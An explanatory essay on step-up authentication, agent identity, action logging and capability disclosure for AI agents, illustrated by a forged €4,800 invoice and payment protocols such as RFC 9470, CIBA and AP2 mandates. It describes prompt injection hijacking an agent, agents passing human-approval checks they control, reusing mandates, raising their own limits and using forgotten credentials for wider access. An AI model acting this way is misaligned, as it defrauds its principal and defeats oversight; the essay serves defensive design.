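# Step-up authentication, identity verification, action logging and capability disclosure as voluntary standards for AI agents

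## What problem are the four measures meant to solve?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, with tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a company database. For example, a program that emails a supplier, reads the reply and places an order is an agent, while a chatbot that only drafts the email is not. People and companies already let agents log in to services, spend money and change records, often with passwords and keys designed for humans or simple scripts. When an order turns out to be wrong, the business that accepted it may be unable to tell whether the customer, the customer's agent or an intruder placed it.

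Researchers, companies and standards bodies have proposed four measures against this problem. With step-up authentication, a service asks a human for fresh or stronger proof of identity before a sensitive action, even though a session is already open. Identity verification establishes which agent is making a request and for whom. An action log records, in time order, what the agent did, with what authority and with what result. In a capability disclosure, a developer or operator tells the public what an agent can do without human involvement and how they tested it.

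### How an agent gets into a service

Suppose a small firm has an AI purchasing agent that monitors its stock and may reorder supplies up to €500. The firm is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The operator is whoever runs the agent. In this example, the operator is a software company that sells the agent as a service, but it could be the firm itself, and it need not be the company that developed the underlying model. The supplier's web shop and the firm's bank are relying parties, the services that must decide whether to accept the agent's requests.

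A relying party has to both authenticate and authorize, two tasks that newcomers often confuse. Authentication is checking that a person or program is who or what it claims to be. Authorization is deciding what an authenticated party may do. A bank can be certain that it is dealing with a firm's bookkeeper and still refuse to let the bookkeeper take out a loan.

The crudest way to connect the agent is to give it the owner's password. The agent types it into the login page, or works in a browser where the owner has already logged in, and looks to the shop like an ordinary customer. A tidier method is to use the shop's API, the interface through which programs call a service. The shop issues an API key, a long string of characters that the agent sends with every request. The key usually keeps working until someone cancels it.

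The better method is an access token, a usually short-lived digital pass that a service accepts as proof of granted permissions. OAuth is the most common protocol for issuing one. The owner clicks a button to connect the agent, logs in on the shop's own page, and agrees to a list of permissions such as "place orders". The shop then issues the agent a token that carries those permissions, and the agent never sees the password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading way to connect AI models to outside tools, began with no authentication and later adopted OAuth, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login.

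South judges that OAuth works well inside one organisation with the user present. It may fall short when an agent crosses from one organisation to another, keeps running after the user has left, or has to respect the different permissions of several users at once. An agent that operates a website through the screen, clicking as a person would, bypasses these controls.

### Why nobody can say who acted

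An invoice for €4,800 arrives, apparently from the firm's regular supplier but with changed bank details. The purchasing agent reads it but cannot make bank transfers itself, so it calls a payment agent from another company and passes on the owner's banking login. The payment agent sends the money. According to the bank's records, the owner logged in with the correct password and paid €4,800.

That record is accurate, but it fits at least five explanations. The owner may have made the payment, the purchasing agent may have misjudged the invoice, the payment agent may have made its own mistake, or a thief may have had the password. Whoever wrote the invoice may also have taken control through prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. The owner cannot prove that they did not make the payment, and could blame the software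 if they did. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, the assurance that a party cannot credibly deny an action afterwards.

The €500 limit did not help because it existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, and nothing at the bank enforced it. South traces part of the problem to the way people instruct agents. Clicking a "pay" button leaves a clear record of intent that an auditor can check later. A user who gives the agent a scanned invoice and says "deal with this" leaves no such clear record, so the agent has to infer how much authority the user meant to give.

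*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the problem as an old one that agents have revived. It says that "Credential sharing is a bad idea in all contexts." Sharing defeats the purpose of a login, which is to tie a transaction to one accountable person or program, and it does the most damage in fields such as payments and health records where non-repudiation matters most. Agents that run on an employee's own computer, under the employee's account, also make it unclear who or what acted, even if nobody deliberately handed over a password.

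A long-lived API key does not prove who is using it, so anyone who obtains it can call the service, and people leave keys in configuration files and logs. Ordinary access tokens share some of this weakness, since a service will accept a stolen token from anyone who presents it. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

Access can also be too broad. An API key typically opens everything an interface offers, and even a modern token may carry permissions much wider than the job requires. Companies have tolerated over-broad access for decades, partly because an employee uses only a fraction of it. NIST worries that an agent tries many ways to reach its goal, quickly and unpredictably. It may delete a whole dataset, or find a forgotten credential and use it to gain further access.

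NIST's remedy is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to bind them to the user or system that operates it. Much of this relies on digital signatures. The signer creates a signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Unlike a password, which the user reveals each time it is used, a signature gives the recipient nothing that would help them forge another. If the purchasing agent signed its payment requests with its own key, the bank could tell them from the owner's and detect whether someone had altered the amount on the way, but it still could not tell whether the payment was a good idea.

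A company's IT department can require these measures internally, but a shop that serves the public cannot impose them on its visitors' agents. NIST concedes that credential sharing and impersonation will continue unless the secure option is also easy to use. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes similar requests from industry coalitions, which called for ways to authorise an agent without exposing a person's main credentials, and for logs durable enough to reconstruct a failure and assign responsibility.

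In *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, Pogorelec (2026) reported on a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which sells tools for building APIs. A quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in production. About four in ten respondents had not worked out how identity should work for agents, and three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program, which leaves no separate identity to cut off if an agent misbehaves. About a third gave each agent its own identity, and only 9% had a process for retiring one.

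*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites worse figures from another source, with 21.9% of organisations treating agents as separate identities and 45.6% running them on shared API keys. The surveys differ too much to average, and both rely on what companies report about themselves, but separate identities are the exception in both.

Careful management does not seem to prevent credential sharing. In the Postman survey, companies that design their APIs before the software around them were more likely to keep an inventory of agents and to give each one its own identity. Yet 43.2% of them also let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0% of companies that do not work this way at all. Pogorelec attributes the difference to the first group running more agents. Postman cautioned that the figures show correlation, and that the first group over-represented executives, who may not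 know what their teams do daily.

### Where the proposals came from

People were arguing over who is to blame for an agent's mistakes before most of these agents were deployed. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, and the company running the agent could have blocked purchases without approval. The user could have declined to delegate spending, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Because each could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others.

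The paper proposes seven baseline practices for every party, so that after an accident someone can ask who didn't follow them. Three are direct precursors of measures discussed here: user approval for high-stakes actions, a ledger of what the agent has done, and a unique identifier that links an agent to an accountable human. A fourth, testing whether an agent is reliable enough for its task, would produce the results that a capability disclosure reports. The paper explicitly excludes methods for stopping attackers from hijacking an agent, which is a large omission if the invoice in the example contains an injected instruction.

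*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring could help regulators and investigators, who need to know where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It proposes attaching an "agent card" to the identifier. The card might list the tools an agent can reach, its permissions and the results of tests on the underlying system. The paper warns that detailed records about agents can amount to records about the people who use them, and it calls for more study before anyone puts the measures into effect.

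A few months later, Chan, Kolt and colleagues argued in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that existing accounts and keys were not enough to identify AI agents. A user account separates one user's activity from another's, but doesn't distinguish between two agents working for the same user. An API key usually identifies a user or device, and only at one service. A program can include an AI system's name in its requests, but an impostor can use the same name. They argued that each instance, roughly one user's continuous session with a system, needs its own ID because two sessions with the same model can behave quite differently if someone has hijacked one of them. They recommended limited experiments, chiefly for agents that move money or contact people, and wanted services to keep admitting agents without IDs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) reduced the minimum to a unique identifier for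 each instance, with certifications and other information optional.

### Four questions about one payment

Each measure answers a different question about the €4,800:

- Did a human approve this? (step-up authentication)
- Which agent is it, and for whom? (identity verification)
- What did it do? (action logging)
- What can it do unattended? (capability disclosure)

If approval is the only measure, the bank holds the payment and asks the owner to confirm it with a fingerprint. The fraud fails if the owner notices the changed bank details. But if the owner trusts the invoice and approves, the bank has evidence that a human agreed and still does not know that two agents were involved. The bank also cannot ask about everything, because frequent requests produce consent fatigue, the habit of approving without reading. Some actions will have to go ahead without human review.

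With identity verification alone, the bank could learn that the request came from a payment agent acting for a purchasing agent, which was acting for the firm. If the request also carried the €500 limit in a form the bank could check, the bank could refuse it outright. But a €480 invoice with the same false bank details would pass. An agent hijacked by prompt injection still presents the same valid credentials. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do.

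A log would show when the invoice arrived, what the purchasing agent read in it and what it passed on, but only after the money had gone. Shavit and colleagues accordingly suggested that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval, and a transfer to a fraudster is hard to reverse. A log also needs to identify who acted, and the entry in the bank's existing log in the example named the owner.

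The disclosure helps earliest, before the firm signs up. If the operator had stated that the agent can call other agents without asking, or that it had never been tested on invoices with altered bank details, the firm might not have given it access to the inbox. But the bank cannot use such a statement to verify who is contacting it on a given day. Otsuka and colleagues add that a model card, the usual document for describing an AI model, does not prove that the model running is the one it describes.

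The measures are more useful together. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues imagine a regulator that receives reports of a scam, reads the agent's identifier from the transactions, looks up the matching agent card, and asks the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. Without the identifier, the regulator could not match the transactions to a card.

### What exists now, and what makes it voluntary

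Most development since 2024 has focused on identity. Otsuka and colleagues compared the main standards and guidance documents in April 2026 and judged one pair of related specifications, SPIFFE and WIMSE, ready for production. These give a running program a short-lived credential after checking its properties. They rated OAuth partial. It handles a single grant from a person to an agent, but lacks a way to track that grant when the agent hands the job to another, as the purchasing agent did. Vendors have begun to sell partial solutions, such as checks on agents modelled on those that banks run on new customers. The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked in February for comments on a proposed demonstration project.

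These published specifications are voluntary standards, which means that no law requires anyone to follow them. A shop may adopt OAuth, adapt it or ignore it. The law does impose some related duties. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires people to be told that they are interacting with an AI system, but as Chan and colleagues point out in the paper on IDs, someone who knows this may still not know which system it is.

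A voluntary standard can still become close to universal. The paper gives the example of HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic and lets a browser check that a site's address is authentic. No central body enforced it. It became normal because people came to understand its benefits and because browser makers, search engines and others pushed for it together. Relying parties can also apply pressure. For example, the paper suggests that financial services might limit how many requests they accept from agents without an ID.

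Contracts and courts can also give force to a standard. A bank might require an operator to keep logs as a condition of access, or an insurer might refuse to cover an agent that can pay invoices without approval. Shavit and colleagues hoped that agreed practices would inform such contracts and judges' decisions about what care a developer, operator or user owed. A court looking at the €4,800 could then ask whether the operator had limited what the agent could spend, and whether the bank should have asked the owner first.

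## How can a service require fresh human approval before a sensitive action?

Before the bank can ask the owner about the €4,800, its software has to tell the agent that the existing login isn't enough and what would be. OAuth has had a standard message for this since September 2023, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued RFC 9470. Bertocci and Campbell (2023) wrote the specification, *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, for ordinary apps, but it applies to AI agents without changes.

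### The step-up exchange, message by message

The bank runs two servers in this exchange. One is a payment interface that carries out transfers. The other is an authorization server, which logs people in and issues access tokens. The owner connected the agent three hours ago, so the agent already holds a valid token and starts with an ordinary request. (The messages here are shortened, with invented names.)

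```
POST /payments
Host: api.bank.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGci...

{"amount": "4800.00", "currency": "EUR", "iban": "DE02..."}
```

The string after "Bearer" is the token. From it the payment interface can tell that the owner logged in three hours ago with a password. The bank wants more than that for a payment of this size, so it refuses:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
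  error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  acr_values="phone_fingerprint", max_age="60"
```

The error code means the human's login doesn't meet the bank's requirements. `acr_values` specifies the authentication level the bank requires, and `max_age` specifies the maximum number of seconds allowed since the human last actively logged in. The bank can send either or both. Bertocci and Campbell caution that "level" is a metaphor, since there is no universal ranking of login methods. "phone_fingerprint" has whatever meaning the bank's two servers share.

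The agent copies both values into a new request and opens it in a browser:

```
GET /authorize?client_id=purchasing-agent&response_type=code
  &scope=payments&acr_values=phone_fingerprint&max_age=60
```

The authorization server now makes the owner log in again, this time with a fingerprint, and then issues a new token. If the owner can't meet the required level, the server should return an error. Otherwise the agent could get stuck in a loop, fetching tokens that the payment interface has already rejected. Decoded, the new token looks roughly like this:

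```
{"sub": "owner@firm.example", "client_id": "purchasing-agent",
 "scope": "payments", "acr": "phone_fingerprint",
 "auth_time": 1796464800, "exp": 1796465100}
```

`auth_time` is the time the owner logged in, in seconds since the start of 1970. The agent repeats its payment request with the new token. The payment interface checks that it accepts the `acr` level and that `auth_time` is less than a minute old before paying.

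An agent that runs for days can often renew an expiring token without involving the human, but renewal leaves `auth_time` unchanged, so it doesn't make an old login look recent.

The new token shows that the owner was present within the last minute. It contains nothing about the payment, so for the rest of that minute the agent could use it to pay a different amount to a different account. RFC 9470 also doesn't require the login page to mention the €4,800.

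### Why a wider permission is not an approval

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a "step-up authorization flow" of its own, and the name is misleading. In the revision of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes what happens when an agent's token lacks a scope, meaning a named permission such as "write files". The tool's server should answer like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
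WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="files:write"
```

The agent then requests a token with more scopes and tries again. A person will often approve the wider access on a consent page, but the specification doesn't require this, so a token with a wider scope doesn't prove that a human was involved. The authorization server interacts with the user only "if necessary", and software that acts on its own behalf, without a user, may go through the same flow.

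WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The user granted administrator access three hours earlier, so the token is still valid and permits the deletion. The deletion goes ahead because MCP gives the server no standard way to pause it until a human confirms they are still there.

RFC 9470 defines that message, but the July revision does not list it among the standards it builds on. A tool's server could still send the message, but an agent that implements only what MCP specifies might not understand it and might respond with an ordinary login request that omits the required authentication level and maximum login age. Authorization itself is also optional in MCP.

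The July revision also makes permissions more durable. When an agent requests a new scope, it should now include all the scopes it requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as a clarification for long tasks that need extra privileges, and it saves users from repeatedly granting the same access. But a permission obtained for one sensitive step stays in the agent's token afterwards. Bertocci and Campbell describe a more cautious arrangement, in which software keeps its old token for routine calls and uses the stronger, short-lived one only where a service requires it.

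### Proof that the agent cannot supply

RFC 9470 sends the human to a login page and lets the bank decide how the login works. That is reasonable when a person is using the browser, but here the agent may be controlling it.

If the bank's stronger check is the owner's password, the purchasing agent in the example already has it. A code sent by email is no better, because the agent reads the inbox. The agent could also read a text message that appears on the owner's computer, or click an "Approve" button on a page it is operating. In each case the bank would record a fresh human login although no human took part. An attacker who hijacked the agent through an injected instruction could also pass the check, using only the agent's existing access.

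Proof of human approval has to come from something the agent can't control. A common choice is a signing key stored on the owner's phone. The agent can request a signature, but the phone unlocks the key only after the owner provides a fingerprint or PIN.

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA), by Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), sets out a standard way to get approval from a separate device. It predates the current wave of agents, and its examples include a bank teller who needs to identify a customer and a shopper who uses a phone to authorise a payment at a till. In both examples, as with an agent, one system asks for approval and the user gives it on a different device.

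The agent contacts the authorization server directly, with no browser in between, and includes a hint about whom to ask:

```
POST /bc-authorize
scope=openid payments&login_hint=owner@firm.example
  &acr_values=phone_fingerprint&binding_message=K7QX
```

The server replies with a reference number for the request and a time limit, such as two minutes. It then sends a prompt to the owner's phone, where the owner authenticates and either approves or refuses. Meanwhile, the agent checks every few seconds for an answer or waits for the server to notify it. The agent receives a token only if the owner approves.

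Two of CIBA's safeguards do not suit agents well. One is the `binding_message`, a short code that should appear on both the user's phone and the device where the request began, so the user can see that the two belong together. If the agent is running in a data centre and the user is elsewhere, the user may have no second screen to compare.

The other safeguard is meant to prevent unwanted prompts. Anyone who knows the owner's email address or phone number might be able to trigger them, so the server may demand a "user code", a secret that only the user knows. Software must not store this code and has to ask the user for it each time, which is impractical for an agent that works unattended. Fernandez and colleagues suggest waiving the code for software that has already established a secure session with the user. The purchasing agent would probably qualify, even after an attacker had hijacked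 it.

### Tying the approval to one amount and one payee

Moving the prompt to the phone doesn't help much if it only reads "Confirm login". The owner needs to see the payment, and the bank needs to know that the owner's approval covers only that payment.

An OAuth scope such as "payments" is too coarse for that. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, added a field in which software can describe exactly what it wants to do:

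```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "4800.00"},
  "creditorName": "Regular Supplier",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE02..."}
}]
```

The authorization server uses this description to ask for the owner's consent, then passes it to the payment interface, which has to enforce it. The server must reject a description that contains fields it doesn't recognise, so an agent can't add a condition that the server would silently ignore. The field also works in a CIBA request, so the amount and the account number can appear on the phone.

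RFC 9470 lets the bank demand a stronger login, but the message has no place for the payment details, so the agent has to know to add them. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), an individual proposal from February, would let the bank refuse a request and send back the exact description the agent should use in the next one.

European Union payment law already requires this kind of link. Under a 2018 regulation that supplements the second Payment Services Directive, a bank that applies strong authentication to an online payment must show the payer the amount and the payee. The resulting authentication code is valid only for that amount and payee. This rule, known as dynamic linking, protects against software that alters a payment after the customer has approved it, whether that software is a virus or an AI agent that makes a mistake.

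Dynamic linking doesn't protect an owner who approves the wrong account. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number on a transfer, and warn the payer if it doesn't. This check is meant to catch invoices like the one in the example, which pair a familiar name with a stranger's account.

### Signing the limits in advance

All the methods described so far require the owner to be available at the moment of payment. If the agent is to reorder stock overnight, the owner has to approve beforehand, and the bank needs stronger evidence of that approval than a sentence in the agent's instructions.

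Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, handles approval with mandates, which are signed statements of what a person has authorized an agent to buy or do, and within what limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers what the agent is buying. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money.

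When the owner is present, the shop signs the final cart. A confirmation screen then shows the cart and the price, the owner approves, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates. AP2 calls this screen the "trusted surface" and requires it to run on ordinary code that behaves the same way every time, not on an AI model.

If the owner will be away, they sign "open" mandates in advance. An open mandate states which shops the agent may use, which items it may buy and how much it may spend, instead of specifying a final cart. It also contains the agent's public key and usually an expiry time. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an instruction to buy a particular pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. When the agent finds a cart that meets the conditions, it signs a "closed" mandate for that cart with its own key and presents the open and closed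 mandates together.

The shop checks the signatures, confirms that the closed mandate refers to the cart it created, and tests the cart against every condition. The company that supplies the card details checks the payment conditions in the same way before it releases anything. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a condition that the checking software doesn't understand counts as failed, and the shop can then ask the human to approve the purchase directly. The shop can also go back to the human if the original instruction was too vague.

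The conditions are this strict because AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and that every agent is a potential attacker. A hijacked agent may still choose a bad product, but the conditions are supposed to cap the loss.

In one version of AP2, the user signs with their own digital credential. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after collecting the user's consent on a confirmation screen. AP2 requires the company to keep that key away from the agent, but the bank would still have to rely on the company's claim that the user approved the payment. A user who disputed the payment would be arguing with the company whose agent made it.

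A hijacked agent could display one purchase on the confirmation screen and obtain the user's signature for another, unless the trusted surface checks that the screen text matches the mandate being signed. In AP2's sample request to buy a $150 rabbit, the text and the mandate are separate parts of the request, and the agent assembles both.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification at version 0.1, follows a similar plan with up to three layers of signatures:

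| Layer | Who signs | What it contains | Typical lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The company that issues the payment credential | The user's identity and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2 | The user's device | Either the final purchase, or the limits and the agent's public key | 15 minutes for a final purchase, 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
| 3 | The agent, if the user set limits in advance | The final payment, for the card network, and the final cart, for the shop | About 5 minutes |

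The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, says Verifiable Intent is a joint project of Mastercard and Google and requires the consumer to complete a biometric step before the agent can buy anything. Mastercard plans to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents. AP2's development has moved into FIDO's working groups.

Verifiable Intent states that software can enforce limits on the amount, payee and merchant, but that brand, colour and size are recorded only as information. If a user authorises up to $300 for a blue tennis racket, software can guarantee the spending limit but must leave the colour to the agent.

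### Stopping a mandate from being used twice

A thief who copies a signed mandate might try to present it again, which is called a replay. Both systems guard against this with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. In AP2, the closed mandate contains a hash of the shop's signed cart, so it doesn't match any other cart, and the payment mandate refers to the same hash. In Verifiable Intent, the records for the card network and the shop must contain matching hashes.

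A thief who steals only an open mandate can't use it to buy anything, because a purchase also requires a signature made with the key of the agent named in the mandate. Short lifetimes limit the remaining risk. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last no longer than the task needs, and its published examples expire after an hour.

The harder case is an agent that misuses its own mandate. Suppose a hijacked agent has an open mandate for one purchase of up to €500, takes it to three shops at once and signs a valid closed mandate for each. Each shop sees only a purchase within the limit. AP2 forbids this: once the agent has presented a mandate, it must wait for a signed rejection before it tries again. But that rule binds the agent's side, which AP2 otherwise treats as a potential attacker. Payment companies are best placed to notice overlapping mandates, and AP2 allows them to refuse these but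 doesn't require it. I would not count on a €500 mandate to cap the loss at €500 unless the bank or card network keeps track of what the agent has already spent.

### The €4,800 invoice under three designs

Take the invoice with the changed bank details again, along with a smaller one for €480 that names the same false account. Suppose the bank accepts payments from agents only with the proof shown in the left column:

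| What the bank requires | €4,800 invoice | €480 invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fresh login on the owner's phone | Paid if the owner logs in | Paid if the owner logs in |
| Approval of the amount and account on the phone | Paid if the owner overlooks the changed account | Paid if the owner overlooks the changed account |
| A signed mandate with a €500 limit | Refused | Paid |
| A signed mandate with a €500 limit and a list of accounts | Refused | Refused |

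The bare login prompt is the weakest option. The owner knows that the agent is ordering supplies, so a request to log in to the bank looks routine, and nothing on the screen reveals the fraud. The prompt does stop a thief who has only the password.

Showing the amount and account on the screen gives the owner a real chance to notice if either is wrong, though an owner who trusts the invoice will still approve the payment. The bank will also reject the payment if the agent or an intruder changes the amount or account after the owner approves it.

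Only the mandate stops the €4,800 payment without relying on anyone's attention, because the bank's software compares the amount with the limit and refuses. A limit on each payment alone is easy to get around, since ten invoices of €480 also come to €4,800. A total budget would prevent this. A draft submitted to the IETF lists budgets, allowed payees and rules for recurring payments among the payment limits that Verifiable Intent supports.

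Two features of the example would cause trouble for AP2 as it stands. The purchasing agent handed the job to a payment agent from another company, but version 0.2 doesn't cover transferring a mandate between agents. The payment agent couldn't use the first agent's mandate, because that mandate names a different key. AP2 also began with card payments and left instant bank transfers for later, whereas companies often pay invoices by transfer.

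An agent can bypass all of these safeguards if the service still accepts the owner's password by itself. The payment agent in the original story logged in this way, and a bank that allows it will never ask for a mandate.

### Deciding which actions are sensitive

RFC 9470 defines how a service asks for a stronger login but not when it should. It gives the example of a shop that requires one for purchases above a price the shop determines itself, and otherwise leaves the decision to each service.

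The EU regulation is more specific for payments. It lets banks skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, as long as the payments since the last check stay within €100 in total or five in number. Banks can also skip it for every payment after the first in a series of the same amount to the same payee, and for payments to anyone on the customer's list of trusted payees. Adding a payee to that list requires strong authentication.

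A rule about amounts isn't enough to catch fraud like the invoice, which was dangerous because of the new account. A bank that checked only the supplier's name would have missed it. For this kind of fraud, checking whether the firm has paid the account number before is probably a better test than any threshold in euros.

Reversibility matters too, as Shavit and colleagues argued. A customer can often dispute a card payment, but disputing a bank transfer is harder. The database in WorkOS's example may be permanently lost if nobody kept a backup.

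Some of the most sensitive actions involve no money. If an agent sends a customer list or a patient's records to the wrong person, nobody can reliably recall the copies. A service that holds such data needs an approval rule based on the type of data and where it is going. Changes to the safeguards should also require fresh approval. Otherwise, an agent could avoid later checks with a single action, such as raising its own spending limit, adding a trusted payee or replacing the phone that receives the approval prompts.

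The service should apply these rules in ordinary code, without input from the agent's model, as AP2 does for mandates. If the model decides whether a payment is sensitive, the same injected text that led it to make the payment can also lead it to treat the payment as routine. The operator still has a role because it and the service have different information. The bank knows that the account is new, but perhaps only the operator knows that the invoice came from an unfamiliar email address.

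Strict rules have drawbacks. Bertocci and Campbell warn that using strong, short-lived logins for routine work leads to frequent prompts, which can cause consent fatigue. If a service asks only some users for a stronger login, an attacker can work out which accounts are worth targeting. A malicious service could also trigger prompts on purpose.

For the firm in the example, a workable rule might let the agent pay accounts it has paid before, up to €500 at a time and €2,000 a month. The owner would see the details of any larger payment, new account number or change to these limits on their phone and approve it there. The €480 invoice would also go to the owner, marked as a payment to an account the firm has never used.

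## Does asking for human approval prevent harm?

Under the rule just described, the firm's owner gets a prompt on their phone for every large or unusual payment. Researchers have good data on how well such checks stop a thief with a stolen password, but the data come from card payments and logins that don't involve AI agents. The evidence on people approving an agent's actions is newer and comes mostly from programming.

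### What strong authentication did to payment fraud

European law has required strong authentication for most electronic payments since 2020. This means giving two independent proofs of identity, such as a PIN and possession of a particular phone. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) collect fraud figures from payment companies across the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

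According to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, card payments made within the EEA in 2024 without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those made with it. For payments to recipients outside the EEA, the rate without strong authentication was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

Nobody chose at random which payments to check, so this comparison isn't an experiment. A bank may skip the check when its risk analysis finds a low risk of fraud, which should make the unchecked payments look safer than average. But fraudsters also look for payments that will escape the check, and might have attacked elsewhere if every payment were checked. EBA (2025) noted that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require strong authentication. Missing checks can't explain all of that difference,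 since even authenticated payments to those recipients had unusually high fraud rates.

Bank transfers show the opposite pattern, with more fraud among the authenticated ones. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the kinds of transfer that banks exempt from authentication. Many exempt transfers are between a customer's own accounts or go through secure corporate systems, where a fraudster has little to gain.

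In card fraud, the criminal nearly always issues the payment, whereas in transfer fraud the criminal usually persuades the customer to send the money. This kind of manipulation grew from 65% of transfer fraud by value in 2023 to 74% in 2024, and total transfer fraud rose 24% to €2.5 billion. Manipulation therefore cost roughly €1.9 billion in 2024, up from about €1.3 billion, while all other transfer fraud stayed near €0.7 billion.

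The forged invoice relies on the same kind of manipulation, and approving it could leave the owner worse off. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in 2024, and the EBA and ECB suggest this may be partly because banks treat every authenticated payment as authorised by the customer.

### What a second login step does to account theft

Studies of logins have found larger effects. Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, examined over 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google asks for extra proof when a login looks suspicious, and the researchers measured how well each kind of proof stopped attackers. Proof tied to a device, such as a prompt on the owner's phone, blocked every automated attack and more than 94% of attacks that began with phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password).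 Questions that tested the user's knowledge stopped as few as 10% of the phishing attacks. When honest users faced these checks, about half failed to sign in at first, although 97% got into their accounts within a short time.

Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) studied Microsoft business accounts in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* They estimated that a second login step cut the risk of compromise by 99.2%, and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. Organisations that turn on the second step may also be more careful in other ways, which may explain some of the difference.

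Both results should also apply to a thief who copies the owner's password out of an agent's configuration file. They don't show what happens when the agent itself asks the owner to approve something harmful. In that case, the owner set up the agent, wants it to finish the job and expects to hear from it.

### How often people say yes to an agent

The largest body of data on this question comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

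A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless. Users' settings are better evidence of whether they check commands. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

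Experienced users let agents run without any manual approval more often than new users do. In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users did this in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, notes on the same study, gives a figure of over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Those people also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for newcomers. They may have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cautions that manual approval was the default. Part of the rise may just be people adjusting the product to their taste.

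*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to decide. A few reports involved both problems. These reports can't show how often approval works, because people seldom report a deletion they prevented.

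### A test with a planted command

To find out whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

Only 143 of the people shown a dangerous command, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check, described below, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that people had approved, and people refused 6 that it had let through. People who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more earlier prompts, the refusal rate fell to about 5%.

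The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything they cared about. A developer guarding a real customer database would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making the automated check the default. Even so, the refusal rate for an obviously dangerous command was only one in seven, so real users could do much better and still approve many dangerous commands.

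### Why more prompts can catch less

NIST compares consent fatigue to MFA bombing, an attack on multi-factor authentication (MFA), which adds a second step to logins. An attacker who already has a password sends the owner repeated login prompts until the owner approves one to make them stop. An agent can cause the same fatigue without an attacker by often asking for approval of harmless actions. NIST warns that approval then no longer provides the accountability it was meant to create.

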